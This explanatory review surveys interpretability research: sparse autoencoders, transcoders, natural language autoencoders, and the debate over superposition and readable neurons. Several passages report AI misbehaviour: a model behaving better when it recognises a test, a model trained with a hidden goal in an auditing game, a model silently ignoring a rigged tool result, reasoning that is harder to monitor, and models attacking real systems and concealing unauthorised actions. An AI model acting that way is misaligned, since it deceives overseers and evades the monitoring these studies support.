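By December 2025, the decision about SAEs had become part of a wider change of strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer its main goal. The team now starts from a safety problem that future models may pose, looks for a measurable "proxy task" on a current model, and tries the simplest methods first.

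The team used its own SAE research as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Zero error would have been fantastic but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error implied about an SAE's capabilities. The team felt it had learned far more from tasks such as probing.

Another example came from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When a team under the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a brief comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, where directions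 computed from a handful of examples mostly failed to steer the model. The rate in Lindsey's experiment might have risen because the direction itself contained something that encourages misbehavior, although Google DeepMind doubted this.

DeepMind still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Researchers using them to study hallucination, for instance, found latents that seem to fire when the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The poor record in classification also had at least one exception. Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not when all the text was in English. In December, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection that includes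 SAEs for its Gemma 3 models.

Lindsey agreed with much of this approach but put less weight on proxy tasks. He found them useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful before that. His team tends to start with an interesting question and try every tool on it until they find something. DeepMind thought this worked for Lindsey partly because his team is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model, where discoveries are easier to make. The two sides disagreed about how to run research, and neither defended SAEs as the best tool for a known target.

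### What Anthropic did with its dictionaries

In 2025, Anthropic used SAEs for the kind of open-ended search that DeepMind still thought they suited. In an "auditing game", Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. SAEs helped them do so. Google DeepMind called this great work but an imperfect test, because the investigators also had a dataset that included a small fraction of suspicious documents used to train the goal. Some of the solutions were essentially sophisticated searches of that dataset.

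Anthropic also extended the dictionary method from what a model represents to how it computes. An SAE rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder takes the input to part of a network and predicts that part's output through a sparse set of latents, so its latents stand in for a step of the computation. Researchers can estimate how much each latent affects later ones and the final answer, then draw an attribution graph, a map of the steps behind one response. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. By the end of a couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model already represents "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line.

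No labelled dataset would have suggested this result, and it is among the better arguments for learned dictionaries. But the criticisms of SAEs also apply to transcoders. Smith and colleagues explicitly included transcoders when they predicted that such methods were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and DeepMind's team later reported that transcoders had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs.

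### Descriptions instead of latents

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a new method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method still compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text, and there is no dictionary. Subhash Kantamneni, the corresponding author, had co-led the negative probing study before he joined Anthropic. Henighan is not an author.

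A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ(z) of the activation. Training reduces the average of:

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that preceded each activation. After this, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model that writes the descriptions when they lead to accurate reconstructions, raised this to between 60% and 80%. As with SAEs, low reconstruction error doesn't require the middle step to make sense to people. A separate penalty and the initial training on summaries keep the text readable.

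Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave two reasons to want an alternative to SAEs. An SAE can only express an activation as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary, which can have unpredictable gaps, and someone still has to work out what each entry means. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that SAEs and attribution graphs taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". These complaints overlap with the critics' findings, particularly on missing concepts, but mostly concern convenience and expressiveness.

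The new method also has a serious fault. Its descriptions contain false claims about the text the model has just read, at a substantial rate that stays roughly flat during training. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

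SAEs partly fill that gap. In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out before using the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this account, since a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". More generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between descriptions and SAE latents, though the descriptions are often more specific than the latents can confirm.

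They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. For the carrot couplet, they changed every mention of the rabbit rhyme in a description to a mouse rhyme, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then replaced "rabbit" about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". In an automated version of the auditing game, AI agents that could read such descriptions found the source of a model's misalignment more effectively than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed without access to the training data, which had been a shortcut that weakened the original game as a test.

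Anthropic kept working on SAEs after this. The June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant, turn-averaged SAEs, from its Fellows Program. The range of tools also kept growing. The October edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026) described an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses a single linear map to read out the concepts a model represents at a given layer.

Another fellow and an Anthropic colleague went back to individual neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits the earlier probing results. But they steered models about as well as trained methods and required no additional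 training.

### The priorities update of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic described a broader change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. The SAE papers belonged to that programme. Over the previous year, Lindsey wrote, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

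Researchers have mostly watched for misbehavior by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey argues that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

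Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, so the team has put significant effort into investigating them.

The team gave these as reasons to redirect its effort, without saying that SAEs had failed. A year earlier, DeepMind had also pointed to more capable models and new safety problems, but it said plainly that it was disappointed with how little progress ambitious reverse-engineering had made, including in its own work.

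## The superposition hypothesis itself is challenged

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved effort away from SAEs, but neither gave doubts about superposition as a reason. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, challenged the theory directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in modern networks are readable as they are, so researchers don't have to untangle them with a second network. His argument would overturn some parts of the superposition hypothesis more than others.

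### Three claims in one hypothesis

Discussions of superposition tend to combine three claims:

- Features are directions in activation space.
- A network represents more features than it has dimensions.
- Unrelated features share neurons arbitrarily, so knowing which things a neuron responds to tells a researcher almost nothing.

Strictly, superposition means only that there are more features than dimensions. If a layer of neurons is in superposition, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they represent several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas.

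Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. There are as many features as dimensions, yet both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron without changing the number of features.

SAEs can also fail when superposition is real. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into a synthetic test, yet three of the four SAE designs recovered few of the features.

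Readable neurons also do not show that superposition is false. In the largest GPT-2 model, each layer has 6,400 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If every neuron were readable and stood for a different concept, one layer would write 6,400 features into 1,600 dimensions, which would be evidence for superposition in the residual stream. Even within the layer of neurons, combinations of readable neurons could represent features that no single neuron represents.

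### Features that need more than one dimension

The claim that features are directions has a known exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for features that cannot be split into simpler ones that either vary independently or never occur together. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. One group in GPT-2 represented the days of the week in order around a circle.

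A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is day 0, day k has the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7). Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, and "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Sunday is also next to Monday, which it would not be on a straight line. Engels and colleagues also found such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They could change the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday by changing an activation's position on the circle.

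An SAE can represent the circle with one latent for each day, but a list of seven latents does not show that the days form a cycle. This finding is compatible with superposition, because two-dimensional features can overlap just as single directions can. But it makes features harder to count, since the week could count as seven features or as one.

### Interference weights

Even a perfect dictionary would leave a problem for tracing whole circuits, the connections through which features produce other features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a preliminary Anthropic note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when two layers hold features in superposition, the connections between those features overlap too. A researcher who calculates the weight from each feature to every other will find many "interference weights", which exist in the network but serve no purpose.

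The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a small example. The toy network has to copy each feature to its own output, which needs five connections, but the product WᵀW contains 25 weights: five of 1, ten of 0.309 and ten of −0.809. The last 20 exist only because the vectors overlap. Olah and colleagues trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where WᵀW has 10,000 weights for 100 useful connections.

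When Olah and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared the effects of SAE latents on output tokens in two language models. The resemblance suggests that real models have interference weights too, though Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

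Discarding small weights doesn't reliably separate the useful weights from the rest, because the two kinds can overlap in size. They did in a second toy model, which computed something more complicated than a copy, and they also do for the base64 latent from "Towards Monosemanticity".

A more principled test is to remove one weight at a time and see whether the model gets worse, but ten million latents make 100 trillion pairs to test. Olah and colleagues tried substitutes that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect. These looked promising when judged by how much of the useful weights' total benefit they kept, rather than by how many useful weights they found.

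Anthropic designed its attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem, by explaining one response at a time. A global account has to cover what the model would do on any input, so it can't avoid the problem that way. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to such an account. They suspect that researchers can ignore these weights when studying alignment, but are not fully convinced.

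Using neurons instead of latents does not obviously help. The output vectors of 6,400 neurons cannot all be at right angles to each other in 1,600 dimensions, so the connections between neurons in different layers will contain some overlap too.

### The cat, the car and the dogs

Cammarata mainly disputes the claim that unrelated features share neurons arbitrarily. Much of the early evidence for this claim, which he helped produce, came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks neuron by neuron, and reported that many neurons and the circuits between them could be understood.

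The best-known exception was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues later cited it to illustrate why neurons are poor units for human understanding. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. If so, the neuron detects one thing, and seemed to detect two only because researchers labelled it by objects instead of shapes.

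*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. This would require a later neuron to respond to the combination. Cammarata reports that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. This removes an influential example of superposition, but the toy models and the later work on language models never depended on it.

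He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After he added ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. This is good evidence that the original architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting them. It does not by itself show how many features either version represents, because an architectural change could line features up with neurons without changing the number of features.

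Comparing versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gives more direct evidence about superposition. Cammarata found that neurons in the smallest versions cover broader concepts. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If networks stored unrelated things together when they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have the most confusing neurons.

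The original toy model allows for this result, because superposition helped there only when features were rare. Language contains a very large number of rare concepts, so a result from an image classifier may not hold for language models.

### How a neuron acquires unrelated meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to detect something closely related to what it already detects, then something closely related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

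One difficulty is that a person can connect almost any two concepts through enough small steps. Watching neurons during training partly addresses this, because it shows whether the steps happened in that order. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1. Predicting a neuron's next branch before it appears would be a stronger test.

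Superposition in the toy models also doesn't require features to share space arbitrarily. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with two groups of features that were never active together. Overlaps between the groups varied more than overlaps within them, and some were very large and negative. Which features share space therefore depends partly on which occur together, even in a network that is certainly in superposition. The two theories disagree about whether features that share a neuron are usually related in meaning.

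### Neurons in modern language models

Earlier measurements suggested that most neurons in language models were hard to interpret. The median neuron in "Towards Monosemanticity" scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

His new audit covers Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and counts "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron in this kind of model computes

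a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the neuron's input, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by a, to the residual stream. The neuron has two poles, one for each sign of a. It pushes the stream towards w when a is positive and away from w when a is negative.

| Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B | Share of poles |
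|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

Cammarata warns that these shares depend on the thresholds chosen, particularly how weak an activation can be and still count, and what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. His tool also made mistakes, such as listing unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron. It looked only at earlier text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. He regards the percentages as a rough guide and included them because early reviewers wanted a number.

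The audit can also miss superposition because it counts poles separately. If a neuron's positive and negative poles have unrelated functions, the audit records two clean poles, even though the neuron stores two features in one dimension. The toy model did the same when it arranged four features as two pairs of opposites.

Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

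Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then sorted its firings into "modes", groups of firings that serve the same function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. The team still concluded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

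Shone and Dunlap (2026), an Anthropic fellow and a colleague at the company, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the same contribution on unrelated inputs, helping produce "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

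In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even though the model's knowledge is spread across groups of them.

### What the measurements leave out

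In the Goodfire results, descriptions of neurons work best when activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence. Strong activations are a reasonable place to begin, but focusing on them makes any unit look cleaner. The Arabic latent in "Towards Monosemanticity" also looked much cleaner when it fired strongly. The 2023 ratings that gave the median neuron a 0 included weak activations, so some of the apparent improvement since then may come from a change in what researchers measure.

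The 95% figure also comes from an easy comparison, because random text will rarely resemble what a neuron detects. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the description wrongly predicts firing on 5% of the others, the description would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Passages that nearly match the description would make a harder test.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined the 2.9% result more closely. Goodfire had left the model's "shared expert", which processes every token, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

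inneratom-ai then applied that limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A description for every neuron would still leave a researcher with an enormous number of parts to fit together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert a sorted set of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on the input token.

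A small average rise in loss is also weak evidence about rare situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but pointed out that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected, harmful behavior. Removing weak activations could leave predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged but still matter for an unusual prompt.

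### Reactions from other researchers

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic praise and sharp criticism before the companion study appeared. Newsroom America summarises three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

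Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is an estimate of the share of poles that have a job a person can name. Naming a neuron's job is much easier than explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

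The essay also attracted commercial interest. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The 90% estimate may soon get an outside test, since inneratom-ai plans to check it with a separate labelling study.
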